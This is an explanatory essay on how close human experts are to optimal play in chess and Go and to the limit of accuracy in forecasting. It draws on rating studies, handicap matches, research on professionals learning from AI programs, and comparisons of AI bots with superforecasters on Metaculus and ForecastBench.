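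Averages also mix easy moves with hard ones. Regan looked at players rated 2000 to 2200 at a 2024 team championship for seniors. They played like someone rated 3235 on moves that took them at most ten seconds, and played like someone rated 1460 on moves that took them five to ten minutes. They probably moved quickly when the right move was obvious, such as recapturing a piece, and slowly when they were in trouble. They would play much worse than their average suggests against an opponent who kept steering them into hard positions.

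### A rating for perfect play

Since average error falls steadily as ratings rise, Regan extended the line to zero error. His 2012 formula is

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

so a player who never makes an error would have a rating of 3571. He had fitted the line to players rated 2200 to 2700, and perfect play lies almost 900 points beyond them.

Draws provide an independent reason to expect a limit near 3600. If a player rated 2800 could draw at least one game in 50 against a perfect opponent, he would score at least 1%. A 1% score corresponds to a gap of 798 points, so the perfect player's rating could be no higher than about 3600. Regan makes this argument about Viswanathan Anand, then the world champion, in the blog post *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012).

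Engines have since reached that estimate but still aren't perfect. Regan's 2026 talk lists Stockfish 16 at 3544, and *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) puts Stockfish at about 3600. His seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025), therefore give a wider range of 3500 to 4000. They start from the top engine instead of a human. If Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any opponent, no player could be more than about 200 points above it, which would put the limit in the 3800s. Regan considers that 25% plausible, but nobody can test it.

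The same notes show that extending the line gives unreliable estimates. With newer games, one version of the calculation put perfect play at 3193, below the ratings of engines that already existed, and another put it above 5000. Regan's analysis has a strength of only about 3100 to 3200, so it can't reliably detect errors by stronger players. He advises taking any estimate above 3100 "with chunks not just grains of salt". Friedel (2026) also argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that draws impose a limit, which he puts near 4000. The argument is sound if chess is a draw, as most experts believe, but the number is his guess.

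Perfect players can also differ widely in rating. Suppose a machine can look up the correct result of every position and chooses at random among the moves that keep the draw. It would never lose, but its moves would often be easy to answer, and a decent club player might draw with it regularly. If it instead chose the drawing move that people find hardest to answer, its rating would be far higher.

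### Why the rating gap is unreliable

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest that any person has reached. A program rated 3600 would be 718 points ahead of him, and he could expect to score 1.6%. Some estimates of the gap are larger. If a player of world-championship strength, at 2800, faces an engine rated 3660, he is 860 points behind and his expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(860/400)) = 1/142 ≈ 0.7%

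That is less than one point in a hundred games, or about one draw in 70 if he loses all the others.

At such low scores, a few draws greatly change the implied rating gap. If the player draws ten games in a hundred instead of two, the gap shrinks from 798 points to 512. A grandmaster who plays only for a draw, with White and in openings he knows well, might add several draws without being any stronger. It would take hundreds of games to distinguish a 2% draw rate from a 4% one, and no top player has played that many serious games against a modern engine.

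The two ratings also come from separate groups of players. *Playing Strength*, a page on a chess programming site, explains that a player's rating depends on the ratings of their opponents. Nearly all of Carlsen's rated opponents are people, and nearly all of Stockfish's are other engines. If someone added 200 points to every engine's rating, the ratings would predict games between engines just as well, but the gap to Carlsen would be 200 points larger. Only games between people and engines can connect the two sets of ratings.

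Top players have played few matches against computers since the mid-2000s. In London in June 2005, Michael Adams, then one of the world's top ten, lost five games to the computer Hydra and drew one. In Bonn in late 2006, the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost two games to Deep Fritz and drew four. Both played at slow tournament time limits. Adams's score implies a gap of 417 Elo points and Kramnik's a gap of 120, but six games are far too few to measure either. Engines have improved enormously since, as their results against each other show, so today's gap is certainly larger than Kramnik's, though it is hard to say by how many Elo points.

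### Head starts in chess and Go

Handicaps help measure the gap between two players when one wins nearly every game. The stronger player gives the weaker one a head start, and they increase it until both win about equally often. Each result then provides more information about the gap.

In chess handicap games, the stronger player usually starts without one of his pieces. In January 2016, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played four games against the engine Komodo, each with a different head start. Each side had 45 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. Nakamura drew the three games in which Komodo gave up material, at most the difference between a rook and a knight or bishop. He lost the fourth, in which he got several free moves instead. The gap was therefore somewhere around a pawn or two, which sounds much smaller than several hundred Elo points.

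However, ordinary engines are bad at giving handicaps. As *Game Intelligence* notes, their evaluations assume an opponent who plays as well as they do. When such an engine starts without its queen, it evaluates every move as losing against correct play, so it has little reason to choose the one most likely to confuse a person. Even weak amateurs have beaten Stockfish when it started without its queen, though they would probably lose to a grandmaster who gave them the same handicap.

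Programmers have since trained versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero specifically for such games. They play moves that are hard for fallible opponents to answer, and they have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. With several hours to think, a grandmaster with an extra knight would probably still win. The handicap a machine can overcome therefore depends on the time limit and on whether it was trained to play with one. This makes chess handicaps a less reliable guide to the limits of other skills, such as forecasting.

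Go has a more natural handicap system. The weaker player puts two or more stones on the board before the game starts, and amateur ranks are roughly one stone apart. An average club player may need about nine stones against a professional, and a beginner many more. Before Go programs became strong, professionals often guessed that they would need about three stones against a perfect player.

The first tests suggested a gap of about two stones between the best players and the machines. In January 2018, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost with two stones to Tencent's program Fine Art. In December 2019, Lee Sedol, who had lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, played three games against the Korean program HanDol before retiring. He split the two games he played with a two-stone handicap and lost the even game. In the handicap games he also had to give back 7.5 points of compensation, so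 his head start was smaller than a normal two-stone handicap. Programs have improved since, so the gap may be larger now.

The same gap in strength can look small in handicap stones and large in Elo points. In 2017, DeepMind estimated that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. That is much less than the gap between a club player and a professional, but on DeepMind's Elo scale the two versions were 1,119 points apart, which means the older one should win about one even game in 600. DeepMind warned that the three-stone estimate applied only to its programs playing each other, so it doesn't imply that a person would have needed three stones against Master.

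### Do professionals get half their moves wrong?

Gavin Leech, in *A ceiling for human expertise*, draws a much bleaker conclusion about human experts from a graph in DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games. The graph shows how often the program's neural network gave the highest probability to the move that a human professional had actually played. The figure never rose above about 50%. Leech reasons that

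1. AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any person.
2. It would choose a different move from a top professional about half the time.
3. So top professionals choose worse moves at least half the time.
4. Go is unusually easy to learn well, because it has few rules and gives quick, objective feedback.
5. So people should have mastered Go more fully than more complicated fields.
6. So experts in those fields probably make suboptimal decisions at least half the time too.

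The third step doesn't follow, because two good players can choose different good moves. According to the University at Buffalo notes, strong chess engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, though all are far better than people. If every position had one best move, at least one engine would be wrong in every disagreement, but the moves are probably more often equally good or nearly so. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* therefore counts a human move as optimal if it ties with the engine's first choice, and Regan reports agreement with equally good moves as a separate statistic.

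In Go, positions with several equally good moves should be common, because winning by more points earns nothing extra and a player who is ahead can choose any move that keeps the win. A reader of Leech's post noted that AlphaGo often played cautiously once it was ahead. A professional in the same position might take more points at slightly greater risk, and that choice would appear on the graph as a disagreement even if both moves won.

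A player may also lose almost nothing by disagreeing with the program. Suppose one player differs from the program on 50 moves and loses 0.02 points each time, and another differs on five and loses ten points each time. The first loses one point in total and the second loses 50, but Leech's count makes the first look ten times worse. To find out how good professionals are, we would have to measure how much each of their moves lowered their chance of winning.

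Leech's first two steps also refer to different systems. AlphaGo Zero plays far beyond human level when it combines its network with a search through possible continuations. The graph shows results for the network's first choice without any search. DeepMind rated the final network alone slightly below the program that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. A network at that level can't be relied on to tell which moves by top professionals are mistakes.

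Even the full programs can make serious mistakes. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 of 15 games. He used a tactic for surrounding its stones that researchers had discovered by training another program to beat it.

Leech acknowledges another problem with his argument, which is that it treats a game as a set of independent moves. Good moves often belong to a plan, and a move that is best in one plan may be useless in another. Treating moves as independent can also make people look better than they are, because many moves in Go are forced replies that any strong player would find, and each counts as an agreement. If a third of the moves were forced and the network predicted all of those, it would have predicted only a quarter of the rest.

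The weaker claim, that professionals made many real mistakes, is certainly right, since they lose to the programs. Their play also improved after they began to study AlphaGo's games, so some of those mistakes were avoidable. But the graph doesn't show how many there were, and the figure of 50% has no meaning outside Go. A doctor answering yes or no would be right half the time by tossing a coin, whereas a Go player often has more than 200 legal moves.

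### Nearly perfect or far off?

The best chess players look nearly perfect when judged by their average error, hopeless when judged by match scores, and a pawn or two behind when judged by the handicap they need. These results are compatible because mistakes accumulate over a game. Suppose that chess is a draw with perfect play, that a game lasts 40 moves, and that a player has the same chance of keeping the draw on every move. Against an opponent who makes no mistakes and punishes every mistake the player makes, the player can only draw or lose.

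| Moves that keep the draw | Games drawn out of 100 | Expected score | Elo points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96 | 48% | 14 |
| 99% | 67 | 33% | 120 |
| 95% | 13 | 6.4% | 465 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 0.7% | 851 |

A player who gets nine moves out of ten right would score about 0.7%, close to the score for an 860-point rating gap. Tinsley's two losses to Chinook would put him near the top row. The table is only an illustration, because real mistakes cluster in difficult positions, but it shows how a player can get most moves right and still lose nearly every game.

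A single bad move can matter more than a player's average error. In the second game in Bonn, Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in a roughly equal position. He had played well until then, and averaging his errors would have spread that blunder over the whole game. *Playing Strength* cites the chess programmer Tord Romstad's observation that a player's strength depends mostly on the quality of his worst moves, rather than his best or average ones.

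So a machine that is only slightly more accurate per decision can win almost every time when one mistake is enough to lose and the opponent can exploit it. When mistakes don't compound and nobody exploits them, the same gain in accuracy improves results only slightly.

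## Do experts improve once machines show them better methods?

A Go professional may lose to a program because he didn't calculate far enough ahead, or because his teachers taught him that the best move was a bad one. Lessons can correct only the second kind of mistake. So if professionals play better after studying a stronger player, a lack of knowledge was partly holding them back, and their earlier level was not the limit of human ability.

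Until recently, nobody could run this test on the world's best players, because they had no stronger player to study. Scientific American reported that Fan Hui, the European Go champion, improved after losing to AlphaGo in 2015, but he was one player with unusual access to the program. Since 2017, other professionals have been able to analyse their games with strong programs, and researchers have graded millions of their moves.

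### Go before and after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They graded each move with a program, much as in chess, but measured losses in the chance of winning instead of in pawns. A move that lowers that chance from 52% to 49% loses three percentage points. To grade the moves, they generated 58 billion hypothetical game patterns, about 10,000 for every human move.

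Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation more often, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Players had probably been avoiding some good moves because they were traditionally considered bad. For example, teachers used to discourage an early invasion at the 3-3 point, close to the corner of the board, but it became common among professionals after they saw programs play it.

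Professional Go players seem to have learned little from watching a program win. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared 749,190 professional moves with a program's solutions. According to a summary in Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), *Computers and chess masters*, move quality stayed fairly stable until a strong free program came out in early 2017, almost a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. The free program let players see how any move changed the estimated chance of winning. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) also found that professionals learned once they could follow a program's reasoning, but not from its moves alone.

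Programs that grade moves may favour their own style, so players who copied it could get better grades without getting stronger. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* therefore checked whether the grades were related to winning. In almost a million moves, none later than move 150, eventual winners gave away an average of 3.43 percentage points per move and losers gave away 3.88, so the grades do reflect strength. A gain of two points is more than four times that difference, though this comparison is rough because the studies used different programs and samples. Elo ratings would hardly show such a gain, because the opponents were improving too.

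Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained more than older ones, and that players in countries with more exposure to AI gained more than players elsewhere. Less skilled professionals also gained more than the best ones. Younger players may have been more willing to abandon habits, or may have spent more hours with the programs.

Bilalić and colleagues describe a study of professional Go players who had no access to the new programs while serving as conscripts in the South Korean army. These players did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. Soldiers presumably also have less time to practise Go, which could explain some of the difference. But the timing, the differences between countries and the conscripts' results all suggest that the programs caused much of the improvement.

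### Did they only memorise openings?

The same results could mean that professionals memorised the programs' opening moves without understanding the game any better. Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, which is what memorising would produce. But they point out that uncertainty is also highest then. With few stones on the board, nobody can calculate what a move will lead to, so players had relied most on tradition in the opening and had the most to gain from correcting it.

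Shin and colleagues looked for improvement that memorising could not explain. Professionals' decisions improved even when they chose a different move from the program's. Decisions also improved at moves 21 to 50, when most games have gone beyond any sequence a player could have memorised. Players also responded better after an opponent departed from the program's recommendation. These results make memorising alone an unlikely explanation, but the study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, and professional games often last more than 200.

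*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the middle game. The researchers measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. They used the Go program KataGo to predict who would end up owning each point, then added a stone at random and saw which groups and disputed areas gained or lost together. They repeated this many times and calculated a single number, which they call tension, from the resulting network of dependencies. Tension is high when one move can affect the outcome in several places at once.

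Since 2016, professional Go players have played games with more tension than their predecessors did, including in the middle game, where tension peaks. Nobody can memorise positions that late in a game, so the players are doing more than copying openings. But the rise started around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues connect its start with earlier programs such as *Crazy Stone*. That is hard to believe, because in 2008 *Crazy Stone* still needed a handicap of seven or eight stones to beat a professional.

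Higher tension doesn't necessarily mean better play, either. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners' games are full of tangled local fights. And a memorised opening could lead two players into a complicated middle game that neither understands. Even in recent games, professionals make errors increasingly often during the late middle game when the game is close, while tournament programs seem to keep their error rates low. So professionals play the middle game differently now, but it isn't clear how much better.

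### Chess players and their computers

Chess players could buy computer opponents from 1977, long before those computers were strong enough to teach the best players anything. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, compared players who gained access to chess computers at different times. They found that players with access improved because they could practice without relying on scarce human training partners. West German players, who could use chess computers throughout the 1980s, improved more than Soviet players, who could not.

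Most of these players were getting more practice rather than a better method, so improvement after machines arrive doesn't always mean that experts lacked knowledge. Gaessler and Piezunka also report that players who trained with computers did not learn to exploit typical human mistakes, because the machines didn't make them.

Strittmatter and colleagues (2020) measured how often top chess players over 125 years chose the move that Stockfish rates best. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, that share rose steadily from one generation to the next, and faster for players born after about 1980. Those players were still learning when strong programs became available at home. But for most of the 125 years computers could not have helped anyone, so players had also been finding better methods by themselves, as Fosbury did in the high jump.

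Bilalić and colleagues graded 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players, including the top 20 from 1985 to 2021. Quality rose steadily over the four decades, without the jumps the researchers had expected in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread, and after AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess in 2017. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s. The newer programs had no significant effect on the best players by 2021, although Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made his playing style very different.

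Timing may explain the contrast with Go. Go professionals went from having no stronger teacher to having a far stronger one within about a year, whereas chess players had already studied with engines for two decades when AlphaZero arrived. Top chess players' moves are also so close to the best available, on average, that further gains would be hard to detect.

Machines seem to have helped young chess players learn faster, whether or not they raised the level at the top. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, a record that stood until 1991. By 2002, the record was 12 years and 7 months. It later fell by only three more months, to 12 years and 4 months. Chess databases and online opponents spread in the same period, so the faster learning can't all be attributed to engines.

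### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

A direct experiment can separate the effect of new knowledge from that of extra practice. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted ideas from AlphaZero that human players did not seem to use, and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. When the program searches for a move, it compares possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for a set of weights, v, that would give the numbers a higher weighted sum at every step of the preferred continuation than at the same step of a rejected one:

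v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the lists of numbers after t moves of the preferred and rejected continuations. Many sets of weights v can satisfy this, so they chose the set whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. They treated each v chosen this way as a possible concept, something that increases when AlphaZero carries out a certain kind of plan.

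Many of these candidate concepts would be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. For each concept, they trained another chess program that didn't yet use it on example positions, and kept the concept only if the program then played similar positions better. They then compared AlphaZero's games with grandmaster games and kept the concepts that depended on patterns absent from the grandmaster games.

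The surviving concepts are hard to put into words, so the grandmasters learned them from examples. In one example, White has strong pieces near Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn with the rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

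Four grandmasters each solved a set of puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles, with gains of 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points.

Those percentages are based on very few puzzles, between 36 and 48 per player. If a third of them came in each phase, each player had 12 or 16 per phase, and the four gains amount to five, three, two and one more correct answers. Someone who can solve 40% of such puzzles would often get two or three more right in one set of 12 than in another by luck alone. But together the gains come to 11 more correct answers out of 52, and luck would produce a rise that large only about 2% of the time.

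Schut and colleagues had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions in between, so the second set could have been easier. The players may also have learned only that, in these puzzles, the natural attacking move is usually wrong and a quiet, odd-looking one is right. Nobody measured whether they won more games afterwards. The experiment is still the best evidence against pure memorising, because the final positions were new to the players. It suggests that even a world champion can learn something useful from a few dozen examples, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

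### Which mistakes can teaching remove?

People fall short of the machines partly because they lack knowledge, but also because they search slowly, have limited memory, lose attention and are inconsistent. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes, but there is some evidence about which respond to teaching.

The Go results show that teaching gives experts some of the knowledge they lacked. But the gains levelled off within two years, and professionals still lose to the programs. The remaining gap could include knowledge that people haven't yet found a way to learn. Schut and colleagues tested only concepts that another program could learn from examples, and AlphaZero may use many others that are too complicated to teach this way.

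Machines search far too fast for people to catch up through training. According to *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a grandmaster may calculate 100 positions before a move and a machine more than ten million. Better judgment can replace some of that search. In 2019, the engine Leela Chess Zero outperformed the best conventional engine while calculating about a thousandth as many moves, because it was better at choosing which ones to look at. People can improve in the same way, but probably not enough to match machines. On DeepMind's Elo scale for Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. So even a person who had learned everything in the network would be far weaker than the full program, unless they could also calculate a great deal.

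Training improves memory only for familiar material, as with the student whose digit span grew but whose span for consonants did not. A Go player who learns new patterns can keep track of more on the board when those patterns appear, but has the same basic memory capacity as before. Cerioli and colleagues suspect that this limit explains why professionals still settle weak groups earlier than programs do. They found that KataGo's games had slightly more tension than professional games even when the program examined only about 100 positions per move, so the program's speed is unlikely to be the whole reason. But they didn't measure anyone's memory, and errors might also rise late in the game because players are tired or short of time.

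Some lapses of attention come from what a player already knows. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, researchers tracked the eyes of expert and novice chess players in positions with a familiar, tempting move and a better one elsewhere on the board. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it throughout, while some experts gradually looked away and found the better move. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Skill therefore helps players reject a familiar move, but less reliably when the move is good than when it is a blunder.

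Other lapses have little to do with knowledge. Kramnik knew how to recognise a checkmate in one move when he overlooked one in Bonn. A habit of checking for threats before every move might prevent some such slips, but Kramnik had surely had every chance to acquire it in well over a decade as a professional. Choi and colleagues found, however, that professionals' errors became smaller as well as fewer after 2017, which suggests that some of their large mistakes had come from ignorance rather than carelessness.

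Inconsistency is the least studied of the five in games. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment sometimes named the right move but chose another, which may have been inconsistency, or they may have misjudged the move. There is better evidence of inconsistency among the clinical psychologists in Goldberg's study, whose judgments improved on average when a formula applied their own weights the same way every time. Teaching them more about psychosis would not have made them more consistent, but a psychologist could get most of the formula's benefit by writing down his weights and adding up the scores by hand. Chess and Go players have no formula that simple to follow.

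## Are people near the limit in forecasting?

Programs beat the best chess and Go players so easily that those players clearly had room to improve. But in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools.

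Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people lose to machines at chess mainly because they calculate slowly, and that speed matters little in most other work. The result of an election, for example, depends partly on chance, which faster thinking can't remove. They believe that chance makes the unavoidable error high in geopolitical forecasting, and that trained people have already eliminated nearly all other error.

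The argument that people are near the limit in forecasting is strongest for teams. Averaging ten people's forecasts largely cancels out individual oversights and bad days, and a simple program can correct a team that is always a little too confident. Most of what anyone can know about an election a month away is public, so an AI would have little extra information to use. If the team's remaining error is mostly due to chance, an AI that read a thousand times as much news would forecast almost no better.

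The prediction would still hold if AI matched the best people and was much faster and cheaper. Only a clear lead in accuracy would refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they haven't settled how large that lead must be, since an AI might gain a small one just by correcting minor human failings such as overconfidence.

### What the Brier score leaves out

Forecasters' scores would settle the matter if they showed how much of the error was irreducible. The Brier score does split into three parts, one of which sounds promising:

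Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, put all the forecasts that gave the same probability into one group. Group k contains nₖ of the N forecasts, all of which gave the probability pₖ, and a share ōₖ of its events happened. Across all groups, a share ō of the events happened. Then

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − ōₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(ōₖ − ō)²

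uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

A forecaster's calibration error is zero if the events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Resolution measures how well she separates likely events from unlikely ones. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of rain in New York, which falls on about 121 days a year. Someone who forecasts a 33% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her resolution is zero and her forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

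Despite its name, uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, not on whether anyone could have predicted them, so it isn't the same as irreducible error. A forecaster who says 80% about events that each have an 80% chance is at the task optimum, and her score of 0.16 is all uncertainty. But she would get the same score if half the events were certain to happen and the other half had a 60% chance. A better-informed forecaster who could tell the two halves apart would score 0 on the first and 0.24 on the second, or 0.12 overall. The first forecaster's calibration error, resolution and uncertainty are the same in both cases, so she can't use them to work out whether she could do better, and would only find out if someone else beat her score.

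### Football, baseball and films

Goel and colleagues looked for signs of a limit by comparing sophisticated forecasts, from markets where people bet real or play money on the outcome, with crude ones from simple statistical models. They did this for more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

The football model started from the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and added half the difference between the two teams' win rates over their last 16 games. If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 8, the model gave the home team a 70.5% chance of winning (58% + 12.5%). The film model used only the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened.

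| Forecast | Football (points in the final margin) | Baseball (probability of a home win) | Films (revenue, off by a factor of) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every event | 14.5 | 0.50 | 6.7 |
| Simple model | 13.7 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Market | 13.3 | 0.49 | 1.9 |

These are root mean squared errors, a measure of typical error, with the film figures converted from a logarithmic scale. The market's error was 3% smaller than the model's for football and, on the logarithmic scale, 6% smaller for films. Goel and colleagues suggested that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

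They also paid ordinary internet users three cents per forecast during one football season. The users' average forecast separated likely winners from unlikely ones about as well as the Las Vegas betting market did, but it was badly calibrated. Its Brier score under the three-part formula was about 0.22. If a simple program had removed the calibration error, the score would have been about 0.21, level with the market. One season is a small sample, and luck inflates both calibration error and resolution when each group contains few games. Still, the result illustrates why Narayanan and Kapoor expect simple tools to close much of the gap between people and AI.

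Scott Alexander, who is more optimistic about AI, replied in August 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He argues that sports are a poor guide because leagues design them to be unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts keep the teams evenly matched, since few people would watch if they already knew the winner. He also points out that the market's gain over the football model, 0.4 points, is half as large as the 0.8 points gained by learning which teams are playing and how good they are. (He calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

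Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about even matches and repeated the comparison using only games between a winning team and a losing one. The markets still had only a small advantage, with errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points against the model's 13.5. The objection also doesn't apply to films, because no one designs them to have unpredictable revenue. But one of the film model's inputs, the number of screens, already reflects forecasts by people in the business, since cinemas give more screens to films they expect to do well.

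Alexander's better evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions are mostly about geopolitics. Its professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. This shows that Metaculus questions are easier to predict than football games, but not that the professionals could have done better. Some of the questions may be as easy as Alexander's example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

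Alexander asked an AI to repeat the sports study with recent bets. It reported almost the same result as in 2010, though he couldn't check its work. If the AI is right, sports markets have improved little in 16 years despite far more money and attention, as one would expect if they were near a limit.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has run the closest thing to a direct test. In spring 2026, 173 AI systems, or bots, forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals forecast 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions. For yes-or-no questions, it used the median forecast of each team and compared the probabilities that the teams had given to what actually happened:

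score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%, the bots score −13 if it happens and +41 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average score in each comparison so far:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
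| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, the professionals were well ahead and the bots showed no sign of catching up. The 95% interval for the gap between them was −28.63 to −11.41 in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 it was −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. The questions differed, but the change is about four times its standard error, so luck is very unlikely to explain it.

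The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, is even closer but less precise. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time. The implied 95% interval is roughly −6.5 to 6, so either side could really be several points better.

Professionals did better against bots individually than as teams. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Teaming up probably helped the bots because their mistakes partly cancelled out. But adding weaker bots made the team worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

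The spring bots lagged on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and led on numeric ones (+3.47), though Metaculus could compare only 21 numeric questions. This difference matters because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about events such as elections, not car deliveries. None of these results separates geopolitical questions from the rest.

### Superforecasters and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable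 from superforecasters.

"Indistinguishable" here means that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy. Cassi's system ranked slightly ahead of the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, but the uncertainty was far larger than the lead. The superforecasters also answered different questions, in 2024. The Institute adjusted for question difficulty but warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

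Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the test worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update as they go. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams, so an AI that matches individuals from 2024 hasn't yet matched the forecasters they meant.

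Good Judgment also suspects that some AIs mostly copy the market. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, the probability that bettors or other forecasters have settled on. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, therefore checked whether ForecastBench's entrants improved on the price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price. None did demonstrably better, after correcting for the chance that some would look good by luck.

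The two entrants in the dispute were the two that came close. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's (95% interval 0.0016 to 0.0354), and Cassi's was 0.0220 better (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403). The difference between them, 0.0047, is about a seventh of the width of either interval.

ForecastBench's own simple AI entrants scored 51.5 on its index without the market price and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% would score 50, and copying the market price would have scored 70.93. The best systems do their own research and may rely on prices much less, though superforecasters saw the prices too. But if AIs do level off near human accuracy, it may be because they take so much from human forecasts, rather than because the remaining error is irreducible.

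About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Including such questions makes differences in skill harder to detect, because nearly all good forecasters give similar answers to them. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%.

Some AIs have made money by disagreeing with the market. One developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi, according to the Hindustan Times. Unless this was extraordinary luck, at least some of Kalshi's prices must have been wrong. But the AI may have won by checking hundreds of small markets that nobody else had time for, rather than by forecasting any one of them better than a careful person could. Developers whose AIs lost money are also less likely to talk to journalists.

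### How much luck is in a cup?

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal tournament for people and AIs, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten.

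A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck largely decides who wins among the best competitors. In the spring test of professionals, which had about 99 questions, the 95% interval around one professional's average score extended six to eight points on either side. With fifty questions, it would extend about √2 times as far, or eight to eleven points, but the average scores of the top nine professionals were all within five points of one another. Cups score forecasts somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but a cup probably can't rank such people reliably either.

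Suppose twenty equally good forecasters compete, and luck moves each one's average score by about five points. On average, the winner will score about nine points above her true level. If ten of the twenty are AIs, they will take the top two places 24% of the time. Actual results change a great deal from one cup to the next. People took the top two places in the spring cup, and only two of the ten best human competitors from that cup were in the top ten partway through the summer.

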